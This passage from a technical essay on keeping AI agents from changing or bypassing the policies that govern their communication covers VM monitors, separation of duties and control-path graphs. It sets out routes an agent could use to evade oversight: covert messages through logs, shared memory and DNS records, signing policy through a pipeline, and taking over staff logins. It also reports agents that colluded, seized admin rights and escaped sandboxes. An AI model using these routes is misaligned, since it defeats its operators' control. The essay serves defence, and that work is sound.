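With both methods, a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error because the unwrapped tool can't connect to anything. However, the wrapper normally performs the action after the gate releases it, and a confined tool can reach only the gate, so it can't contact an outside service even with approval. A working system therefore needs another program, outside the confinement, to carry out approved actions, much like He and Yu's broker. The confined framework tests didn't cover this part because they used scripted plans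 and contacted no outside service.

### Shared files and memory

Neither method covers messages that stay on the machine. Suppose the build agent and the audit agent run on the same node, and the build agent writes its logs to a folder that the audit agent reads. The build agent can put a message in a log without opening a network connection. The agents could also pass messages through shared memory or local connections between processes.

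Khan also tested a seccomp filter, which limits the system calls a process can make. The filter stopped a test tool from getting data out through a file, a local connection and shared memory, all of which had worked without it. However, it blocked all file writes, and an agent that builds software has to write files. Landlock, another Linux feature, can limit writing to one folder. In Khan's test it left reading unrestricted, so the audit agent could still have read the build agent's folder.

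To close this channel, the company must also restrict what the audit agent reads, or run the agents on separate machines without shared storage. Either way, the build agent's official output remains a channel.

Rules about system calls are also easy to get wrong. *ClawLess* (2026), which describes a monitor of this kind, points out that Linux has pairs of calls that do nearly the same thing, such as `open` and `openat`. A rule that covers only one of them can be bypassed by using the other. Policy writers think in terms of files and destinations, and a program has to translate their policy into rules for every relevant call.

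### Kairos holds an action until its purpose is clearer

SoundGate relies on wrappers to report what an agent is about to do. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the check at the edge of a virtual machine, where it needs no cooperation from the agent. The agent runs in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, and reaches the user's working folder and the network through channels that the host controls. A tool call, a shell command and a script the agent wrote all reach the monitor as file operations and network requests.

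The monitor can allow an action, refuse it or defer the decision. Deferral helps because the first step of an attack often looks like normal work. In one example, a web page contains an instruction for a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks for good reasons, so the monitor defers the decision. It stores the hook in a copy of the folder that only the agent can see and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, and the monitor blocks it. A separate language model then reviews what happened and discards the hook, which never reached the real folder.

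Network requests are harder to defer. If a request changes something and the agent doesn't need the answer, the monitor can hold it and return a placeholder. But an agent fetching a page needs the real answer, so the monitor must decide at once whether to allow the request.

The policy first refuses anything the operator has expressly forbidden. It then allows an action if the values that determine what the action does, such as the destination or the command, come from trusted sources and the data it carries is permitted to go to that destination. The reviewing model, or a person in its place, decides everything else but can't override a refusal. In the running example, a rule that forbids all requests from the build agent to the audit agent's address would hold however persuasive the build agent's reasons were.

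Hempel and colleagues separate this judgment, which can be wrong, from confinement, which they guarantee even for a fully hostile agent. The guarantee assumes that the monitored channels are the only ways out, that the provider of the agent's language model doesn't cooperate with an attacker, and that the host and the monitor work correctly. It doesn't cover covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine, and OpenAI's agents managed both in OpenAI's own tests.

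The assumption about the model provider also affects whether the agents can communicate with each other. The monitor logs the agent's traffic with the provider but always lets it through. If both agents use the same account and the provider stores files for its customers, they might be able to exchange messages through those files.

Kairos stopped most attacks in tests that used planted text to try to redirect the agent. The first two figures in each row are attack success rates.

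| Benchmark | No defense | With Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, agent on GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% and 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, attacker adapts, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% and 65.3% |

A stricter version that refused everything not trusted under the policy stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks but completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. On that benchmark, deferral therefore let the agent complete many more tasks without measurably weakening security.

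These scores are weaker evidence for the virtual machine boundary than they look. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. This gave the monitor the tool's name and arguments, which it wouldn't see at a real boundary. The researchers separately measured the overhead of the real file and network channels at about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request. The attack results show that the decision method works well when it has the tool's name and arguments, but they don't show how well it works with only file paths and web requests.

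Kairos might also slow an administering agent considerably, because many steps in a typical deployment depend on earlier ones. After creating a server, for example, the agent usually needs the server's identifier for the next step, and a placeholder won't work. Under attack on the open-ended benchmark, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual success, but those with two or more kept only 62%.

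### When the agent has root on the node

An agent with root on a node can unload eBPF programs, move processes between network namespaces, replace a sidecar and change the cluster's network plugin. Agents commonly have root, because installing drivers, updating the system and diagnosing network faults often require it. The node's kernel can't be the enforcement point for such an agent, so the company has to put the check below that kernel or on another machine.

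If the node is a virtual machine, the cloud network is the obvious place to enforce policy. AWS applies security groups outside the customer's virtual machine, so root access inside it doesn't give an agent control over them. On AWS's current servers, a separate card with its own processor handles this network traffic. The agent can still change a security group through AWS's API if its credentials allow it.

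AWS documents two gaps in security groups that affect the example. When someone removes a rule, open connections can continue until they time out. If the network team withdraws the build agent's access while it is connected to the audit agent, the two may keep exchanging messages. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of remembered decision. Security groups also don't filter requests to AWS's own DNS service. If the build agent can edit the company's private DNS records and the audit agent can look them up, the build agent can send text to the audit agent in a record.

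A company that owns its machines can install a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The card applies the firewall rules after traffic leaves the host. Nvidia's BlueField cards have a mode in which the host's administrator can't manage the card from the host, so people manage it through a separate connection. In this mode, an agent with root on the host can construct any traffic, but the card forwards only what the rules allow. The protection fails if the agent also administers the management network or the server that supplies the card's software.

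Each of these checks covers only the traffic that reaches it. Two containers in one virtual machine exchange messages through that machine's kernel, so the messages don't pass through the cloud firewall or the network card. Two virtual machines on one physical host may also communicate without using the card, unless the company routes their traffic through it. The build agent and the audit agent therefore need separate machines, and if the build agent has root on a physical host, the audit agent shouldn't run on that host.

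*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) describes a way to keep the check on the same physical machine as the agent, even if the agent controls its own kernel and the host is hostile. It pairs the agent's virtual machine with a second one, and the processor isolates the two from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network device, so it must send file and network requests to the second machine, which checks them, holds the real credentials and keeps the log. The firmware fixes this arrangement when the two machines connect, and neither the agent nor the host can change it while the machines are running.

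The log also goes to an append-only ledger elsewhere, and the second machine opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded the connection. If an attacker later takes over the second machine, the earlier ledger entries remain. OpenAI's main record of its agents' messages did not have this protection.

In tests on 12 agent tasks, Airlock increased the average completion time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. Transfers between the two machines were 51% to 70% slower than transfers between programs on one machine, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the language model. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates them. They report no test in which an agent tried to break out. They plan to study moving the second machine's work to a network card,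 an idea they say Nvidia promotes under the name Sentry.

### What verification covers and costs

Moving a check to a lower layer makes it harder to change, but it doesn't make it simple enough to verify. The best-known fully verified system component is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that provides only basic functions such as memory protection and message passing. In 2009 Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing the methods and tools.

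The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors and covered isolation between programs, but not timing channels. The proof also doesn't check how a company configures the system. If the company gives the build agent and the audit agent access to the same region of memory, seL4 will correctly let them communicate through it.

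The software that usually controls traffic in a cluster is far larger than seL4. Envoy, the proxy in many service meshes (systems of sidecars that manage traffic between services), and the network plugin Cilium each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Both also run on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying 300,000 lines would take nearly 700 person-years. The true effort would probably be greater, since interactions between parts multiply as a program grows, and developers change these programs every week.

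The newer designs make small additions but rely on large existing systems. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines, of which only 629 are in the firmware that isolates the virtual machines, but its trusted computing base also includes the second machine's whole Linux kernel. Kairos relies on its host, the hypervisor and a proxy that decrypts web traffic. Hempel and colleagues state that the trusted parts must be small enough to validate, but they assume rather than prove that these parts are correct.

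Khan tried a less laborious approach. He proved the main properties of a mathematical model of SoundGate and used a program to examine nearly 75 million of the model's possible states. He then ran the same 12 million random operations through the model and the real gate and got the same results from both. The process revealed two errors that earlier tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice. This is strong evidence that a small deciding component is correct, but it doesn't prove the running program correct or cover the operating system or the wrappers. It is also a much more realistic goal for most companies than a proof like seL4's.

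### What lower layers can't see

Suppose the build agent sends the relay a message that hijacks the audit agent. A network card detects a connection from 10.0.1.7 to 10.0.3.5 on port 443 carrying encrypted data, just as it would if the message were an honest explanation of a firewall change. As Tran and colleagues put it, enforcement without context can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved recipient, but not from telling an approved one too much.

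Checks nearer the agent can use more information. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, which applies rules to messages between agents and to tool calls, so a rule can refer to the kind of request as well as its destination. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of a virtual machine is already too low in the stack to enforce many such rules. Their monitor therefore has to pass those decisions to the reviewing model, which an attacker may be able to manipulate.

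The agent often knows the most about the task, so *ActPlane* (2026) has agents turn written instructions into exact rules that the operating system enforces. This is useful when an agent adds restrictions to its own work, because the rules can block mistakes in programs it starts. It is a poor way to set a communication policy, because the build agent would be writing the rules about whom it may contact.

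A company can instead make the decision where the context is available and enforce it lower down. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes making a single decision based on the full situation, including who delegated the task, and having existing network, identity, device and data controls carry it out. A prototype of the policy engine made decisions in a few microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the whole system with live agents. The main difficulty is probably getting each control to apply the decision faithfully, rather than speed. For example, a firewall that filters only by address can't apply a decision about the content of a message.

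The running example can use two separate checks. A security group or a network card lets only the relay connect to the audit agent. The relay runs on a machine that the build agent doesn't administer, and it decrypts, checks and records each message. Even if the build agent gains root on its own node, it still has to use the relay to reach the audit agent.

The low-level rule is short and rarely changes, so people can review it carefully. The relay is harder to trust because it has to interpret whatever the build agent sends, and a flaw in the relay's code could let a message take control of it. The network rule should therefore also restrict the relay to connecting only to the two agents and the log.

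## Separation of duties: checking that no agent can reach the policy

The relay and the network rule keep the build agent and the audit agent apart only as long as neither agent can change the relay or the rule. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive change among several parties so that no one party can make it alone. Assigning the duties to different parties is easier than checking that the agents' permissions, including indirect ones, respect the division.

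### Two keys, and a rule for certifiers

Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that a lock with two keys is useful in computers too. If different people, programs or organizations are responsible for the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. These three failures correspond closely to the three ways an agent might break a communication policy: by mistake, because someone has hijacked it, or in pursuit of its own aim.

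David Clark and David Wilson turned bookkeepers' separation of duties into rules for computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example, different people authorize a purchase, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment, so a false payment requires several people to conspire. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures, and a list specifies who may run which procedure on which data. Someone must certify that each procedure is sound, and that person may not run it, so at least two people must take part before a new procedure is used.

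The build agent runs infrastructure procedures, so under this rule it may not certify them. It therefore can't approve the pipeline file, the Rego rules or the relay's configuration, because they determine what a later run may do.

Nash and Poland describe a widely used commercial product that protects financial transactions and separates duties sensibly, yet doesn't satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. They also discuss dynamic separation of duty, in which the limits depend on what someone has already done. For example, two engineers may both propose and approve changes, as long as neither approves their own. This is riskier with an agent that can create service accounts, because it could propose a change under one account and approve it under another. The check has to compare who controls the accounts, because comparing account names would miss this.

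For the communication policy, the company needs to separate three roles.

| Role | Who has it in the example | What it must not include |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a change | The build agent, or anyone else | Merging or signing rules, or changing the relay |
| Approving policy | Two people on the network team | Running the relay |
| Operating the enforcement point | A platform engineer | Signing rules |

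The platform engineer could still replace the relay with a program that ignores the rules. The relay's machine can prevent this by starting only software that someone else has signed. A firm with one employee can't give these roles to different people, but it can still keep the agent out of the second and third, which is the most important separation here.

### Control paths as a graph

A company can find control paths by drawing a graph. Each identity and each resource is a node. An edge runs from *u* to *v* if whoever controls *u* can change *v*, or act as *v*, without anyone else's help. Let *R*(*a*) be the set of nodes that agent *a* can reach by following edges. Let *T* contain the policy store, the enforcement point and the keys that sign policy, along with the deciding component if it is separate. The policy is outside the agent's write access only if

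*R*(*a*) ∩ *T* = ∅

A change that needs two people doesn't fit this definition, because control of one person's account isn't enough. Such a step can be written {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *v*, meaning that someone who controls both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can control *v*. The calculation starts with a set *C* that contains the agents. Whenever *C* contains everything on the left of a step, the calculation adds the node on the right, and it stops when there is nothing left to add. A computer can do this quickly even for a very large company, because each node is added at most once.

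*C* should start with all of the company's agents, because they might act together. OpenAI's agents acted together in July, though no one had planned it. If the calculation starts with one agent at a time, it will miss any step that needs two accounts controlled by different agents.

Text is harder to represent. If the audit agent reads the build agent's messages, one of those messages might hijack it, so the graph should, to be cautious, include an edge from the build agent to the audit agent. The audit agent then shouldn't have write access to anything in *T* either. People also act on what they read, but if the graph had an edge from each agent to everyone who reads its proposals, no policy that people control would pass the check. The graph therefore has to omit those edges, on the assumption that agents can't talk people into a bad approval, and the company has to examine separately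 how well its people review changes.

### Nine nodes in a small firm

Suppose a small firm runs the relay on its own machine, outside the cluster. The relay loads a rules file only if the file has a valid signature. The build agent has no direct rights to the policy repository, the signing key or the relay. The firm's graph has these edges:

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build agent | Code repository | The agent merges its own changes |
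| Code repository | Pipeline file | The file is in the repository |
| Pipeline file | Deployment role | The pipeline runs the file's commands under this role |
| Deployment role | Cluster | The role deploys and configures everything there |
| Deployment role | Signing key | The role uses the key to sign software releases |
| Signing key | Relay | The relay loads any rules signed with this key |
| Cluster | Human owners | The login service for staff accounts runs in the cluster |
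| Human owners | Policy repository | The owners merge the rules |
| Human owners | Signing key | The owners sign the rules |

Only the human owners have an edge to the policy repository, so someone who checks that repository's permissions will find nothing wrong. Following the edges from the build agent gives a different result:

1. code repository
2. pipeline file
3. deployment role
4. cluster and signing key
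5. relay and human owners
6. policy repository

The agent can reach every other node in at most six steps. The shortest path to the relay goes through the pipeline file:

build agent → code repository → pipeline file → deployment role → signing key → relay

The agent could edit the pipeline file to add a command that signs new rules. The pipeline would run the command under the deployment role, and the relay would accept the new rules even though the policy repository still contained the old ones. The mistake was using the same key for software releases and policy, which probably seemed harmless to whoever set up the pipeline.

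The firm creates a separate key for releases and removes the deployment role's access to the policy key. This removes the shortest path, but when the firm recalculates, the build agent still reaches all eight other nodes. The agent can use the deployment role to change the login service in the cluster, log in as one of the owners, and then sign rules or merge them.

The firm then moves staff logins to a service outside the cluster that only the owners administer.

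| Change | What the build agent can reach |
|---|---|
| None | All eight other nodes |
| Remove deployment role → signing key | All eight other nodes |
| Also remove cluster → human owners | Code repository, pipeline file, deployment role, cluster |

The remaining four nodes are the ones the agent needs for its job, and none is in *T*.

Moving the pipeline file to a repository that the agent can't change would have cut both paths at once in this graph. That is also worth doing, but it is easy to get wrong because many pipelines run test scripts from the code repository with the same credentials, which adds an edge straight from the code repository to the deployment role. Cutting the edges close to the key and the owners is more reliable because it protects them from every path that leads to the deployment role or the cluster, including paths missing from the graph.

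The firm could also require two owners to sign each set of rules. This would have added no protection while the login service was in the cluster, because an agent that controlled the service could have logged in as both owners. Both keys would have depended on the same system, which Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to separate them is meant to prevent.

### Why no program can check every system

The graph shows the permissions at one moment, but the build agent's job includes creating roles and changing permissions. A more useful check would determine whether any sequence of permitted changes could give the agent access to the policy. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can determine this for every system.

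Their model adds commands to an access matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells, and if they are, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. One command might let Sam give Joe the right to read a file that Sam owns. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't already contain it.

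The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and so does the machine's current state. Commands simulate the machine's moves by changing these rights. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no program can determine for every set of permissions whether it will leak that right.

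The tape can grow without limit because commands can create subjects. If nobody can create anything, an algorithm can always answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst cases. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Tripunitara and Li later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard that case is. Few real systems are this simple, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes.

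Harrison and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, just as a mathematician can solve many individual problems of a kind that has no general method. An administrator only needs an answer for one company.

They also explain why the test should leave out actions by people whom the company trusts not to give away access to the policy. The owners can always give that access away, so a test that includes their choices will always report a leak. In the nine-node graph, the owners remain as nodes that an agent might take over, but the calculation doesn't start from them.

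### A model with a fast answer

In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) showed that the question becomes easy if the rules for passing on rights are simple enough. They warned that even simple rules can interact in very complex ways, so informal arguments often leave out something an adversary can use. Their approach became the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph and uses four rules to change it.

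| Rule | What it allows | A cloud equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Take | If *x* has "take" over *y*, *x* can acquire any right that *y* has | Taking on a role |
| Grant | If *x* has "grant" over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has | Adding permissions to a role |
| Create | *x* can create a node and have any rights over it | Creating a server or an account |
| Remove | *x* can give up its rights over a node | Detaching a permission |

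According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, *x* can acquire a right over *y* only if somebody already has that right and a suitable chain of take and grant edges connects that holder to *x*. A program can run this test in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create as many new nodes as they like.

In this model, rights can move in either direction along a take or grant edge if the agents at both ends cooperate. Suppose the build agent has "take" over the audit agent, and the audit agent has no rights over the build agent. The audit agent can still get the build agent's right to change the firewall. It first creates a new account, with take and grant rights over it. The build agent takes the grant right from the audit agent and uses it to give the account the right to change the firewall. The audit agent then takes that right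 from the account and can change the system it audits.

People who guard a policy won't cooperate with an agent, so Bishop's test for theft is more relevant. A right can be stolen if the thief can acquire it without any of its original holders granting it. This requires the thief to gain the "take" right over one of the holders. The small firm's most important check is therefore whether an agent can act as anyone who has rights over the policy.

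Bishop also covers information that moves when no rights change. Under the "post" rule, *z* can pass information to *x* if *z* can write to something that *x* can read. He compares this to a mailbox, and OpenAI's agents used Artifactory in this way. With these rules, the earlier test that removes the relay from the network graph can also cover shared files and other stores. A chain can't contain two passive stores in a row, because some program or person has to copy the message from one to the other. Backup and synchronization services do this copying, so the graph has to treat them as active.

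### What this means for cloud permissions

The take-grant model is fast because it leaves out much of what cloud permissions can express. A subject with "grant" can pass on any right it has, and the model cannot express a rule that blocks the transfer based on the time of day, a tag or an organization-wide limit. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can find security flaws in existing computer systems, but only with the proper extensions.

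Real cloud permissions also include deny rules, such as those in service control policies. A deny rule removes an edge, so the right to delete the rule has to count as an edge too. Conditions are harder to handle. If a role is available only during a maintenance period, a cautious analysis treats it as always available. This produces false alarms, but a result of "no path" holds whether or not the condition is met.

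The company can also make the question easier by restricting what agents can create. Bishop describes a class of systems in which safety is decidable. In these systems, a new subject never has more rights than its creator, and types of subject can't create each other in a circle. AWS's permissions boundaries and Kubernetes' check on new roles help meet the first condition. The second is easy to break, for example if the build agent can create a pipeline that can start new build agents.

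Commercial tools, such as BloodHound Enterprise from the security company SpecterOps, already calculate control paths. According to SpecterOps (2026), the tool covers more than 20 types of AWS resource and over 150 kinds of edge, evaluates service control policies and permissions boundaries as well as ordinary permissions, and can follow a path across accounts. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* gives the example of an attacker who compromises an identity through a pipeline and uses it to reach an administrator role, which is very close to the small firm's problem. According to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026), the tool's graph also includes GitHub and Microsoft's identities for AI agents.

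These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, and none measures how many paths the tool misses. AWS has more than 200 services, so a tool that covers about 20 resource types leaves out a lot. A missing edge is worse than a false one, because it makes the result look safer than it is. The tool also can't detect that a company's relay accepts anything signed with a certain key, so somebody at the company has to add that edge.

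Help Net Security reports that the product can connect its findings to a company's approved AI agents so that they can help decide what to repair first. That could save a lot of work, but the findings also list routes to the company's most important systems, so the build agent shouldn't be able to read them.

The company also has to decide how often to recalculate. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) tracked the permissions of service accounts and similar identities in a large organization's Microsoft Azure cloud. Some identities repeatedly returned to the same sets of permissions, and Parisel found lasting patterns of escalation that a single snapshot couldn't show. For example, an agent that gets a powerful role every Tuesday for a migration would look harmless in a check run on Wednesday. The company should therefore recalculate before it applies any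 change to permissions, and reject the change if it would create a path from an agent to *T*.

The program that recalculates the graph becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the build agent can edit the list of edges, or the account that collects them, it can hide a path. Even a perfect graph describes only a model of the system. Bishop calls a model "safe" when nobody can reach a forbidden state, and reserves "secure" for a real system that also implements the model correctly. OpenAI's agents became administrators of Artifactory through a software fault, which would not have appeared in any list of permissions.

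### People who approve without reading

If the graph has no path from an agent to the policy, the agent can't change the policy without a person's approval. But people may approve changes without reading them.

There is reasonable evidence that people can miss a harmful request when they review what agents ask to do. Alexey Grigorev let his agent run the command that destroyed his database, and Barrak and colleagues found that agents' requests to add infrastructure are much longer than people's. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But someone who has correctly approved hundreds of requests isn't well prepared to notice a harmful one.

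Persistence makes this worse. Suppose a reviewer catches a harmful change 95% of the time, and the agent can submit variations of it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 attempts, that is about 64%. Real reviewers should become suspicious long before then, but only if the same people see the requests and remember them. The company can limit how often an agent may resubmit a refused policy change, and can show each reviewer the earlier refusals.

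Reviewers also do better with fewer and clearer decisions. The communication policy of two agents and a relay should rarely change, so it can have its own approval process, separate from daily infrastructure requests. The reviewer should see the effect of a change as well as its text. A message such as "this gives the build agent a path to the signing key" is much harder to overlook than one altered line in a long request. The program that produces the message and the screen that displays it must both be outside the agents' control.

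Separation of duties is useful even when reviewers are imperfect. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and says its purpose is to create an opportunity for human judgment. Requiring approval from two people who each read carefully half the time is still better than giving an agent direct write access, provided that the second doesn't approve simply because the first did.

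### AI reviewers, and agents that draft the policy

A second approver only helps if it fails independently of the first agent, and two AI models may make the same mistake. A company that has one AI agent approve another's changes takes this risk in exchange for a reviewer that doesn't tire, reads every line and responds within seconds.

If each of two reviewers misses a harmful change with probability *m*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both miss it is

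*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes (*m* = 0.1) and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful changes get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so adding the second reviewer reduces missed changes by only half as much.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The result can't be used in the formula, because the tests didn't involve reviewing infrastructure changes and 60% agreement isn't the same measure as *ρ*. But it does suggest that choosing a reviewer from another company won't make its errors independent.

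A planted instruction that hijacks the author may also hijack the reviewer, because the reviewer reads text that the author wrote or copied. The monitors that Li and colleagues tested read such text too.

An AI reviewer is still useful if it can only refuse. A person must also sign any change it approves, and its refusal stops the change or sends it back, so this reviewer has no edge to the policy in the graph. The drawbacks are that it will delay some changes unnecessarily and that human reviewers may be tempted to relax because a machine has already looked.

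Separation of duties is also a problem when agents draft the policy itself. A person could ratify each rule written by an agent such as the one in *ARPaCCino*, which would formally separate the duties. But the agent's draft would still determine what the reviewer considers, and a missing rule is hard to notice because nothing in the text points to it. The gap in Podala Narasimha's sample admission rule was hard to notice for the same reason.

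People should therefore write down what the policy must achieve before an agent drafts it. For the two agents, people could list ten connections the rules must block and ten the rules must allow, and a program could test every draft against the list. The agent shouldn't be able to change the list.

Wu and colleagues suggest another limit, which places a Root Policy above an Operational Policy and requires both to permit an action. The Operational Policy can require extra evidence before an action runs, but it can't remove, weaken, rename or reinterpret any Root Policy requirement. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence doesn't count. In the example, people would write the root rule that all messages must go through the relay, and the build agent could draft operational rules that add further checks.

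An agent that can only add restrictions could still cause trouble, for example by blocking the audit agent's reports to people. The root policy therefore has to protect the connections that must stay open as well as forbid the others. No drafting agent should be able to override either part.

### Emergencies

Getting two approvals takes time that a company sometimes doesn't have, as in the July 19 takeover at OpenAI and the deletion at PocketOS.

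Neither case is a good argument for letting agents change the policy. OpenAI needed a faster way to stop something, and stopping an agent, withdrawing a credential or closing a connection usually doesn't need a second approval. A company can let any engineer do these things alone, and let an automatic monitor do some of them. Opening a connection or relaxing a rule should still need two people. Mistaken stops can cause outages, but people can usually reverse an outage, unlike a forbidden message.

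Some emergencies require relaxing a rule. The relay might fail while the audit agent is the only way to find out what went wrong, or the approval system might be down. Break-glass access covers such cases, and the company has to decide in advance who holds it.

Only people should hold break-glass access. An agent that holds it has a standing right to change the policy, whatever its instructions say about emergencies, and the graph must include that edge. The people should be named individuals, and two of them should have to act together. At least one should come from outside the team that runs the build agent, because that team will be under the most pressure to get the agent working again.

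A firm should also have more than two holders. If each is reachable 90% of the time, two holders are both reachable 81% of the time. At least two out of three are reachable 97.2% of the time, and at least two out of five 99.95%. But each extra holder adds a person an attacker could deceive and a device to protect, so three to five seems reasonable for a small firm.

The emergency credential must not depend on the systems it is meant to rescue. If it uses the ordinary login service, it may be unavailable during an outage, and an agent that administers the service can use it at any time. The log should go to a place that neither the agents nor the holders can edit, and every use should alert someone who isn't a holder. Afterwards, the company should replace the credential, remove any temporary rules and recalculate the graph, because a firewall opening made during an emergency is easy to forget.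 The holders also need to practise, so that they find problems such as an expired key before an emergency.

An agent can influence an emergency without holding the credential. It may have caused the outage, by mistake or on purpose, and it may also diagnose the fault and draft the command to fix it. The people who hold the credential will be tired and in a hurry. Before they open a connection that the agent has asked for, they should at least get the facts from a system it doesn't run.

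### People whom the agents don't administer

For a communication policy, the chain in Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara has to end with people, and the agents must not administer the authentication those people use.

Ordinary administrative work can break this condition. An agent that resets passwords can reset an owner's password and log in as that owner. An agent that manages staff groups can add its own account to the network team, and the Kubernetes rule that trusts that group will then cover the agent. An agent that processes new employees might add an employee who doesn't exist. The graph needs edges for all of these abilities, although none of them looks like a permission to change policy.

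A hardware key that requires a touch prevents an agent from signing without a person present, but the key usually signs whatever the computer sends it. If the build agent also manages the owners' laptops, it could show one set of rules on the screen and send another to the key. So the owners need at least one computer for reading and signing policy, and one way of logging in to it, that no agent manages.
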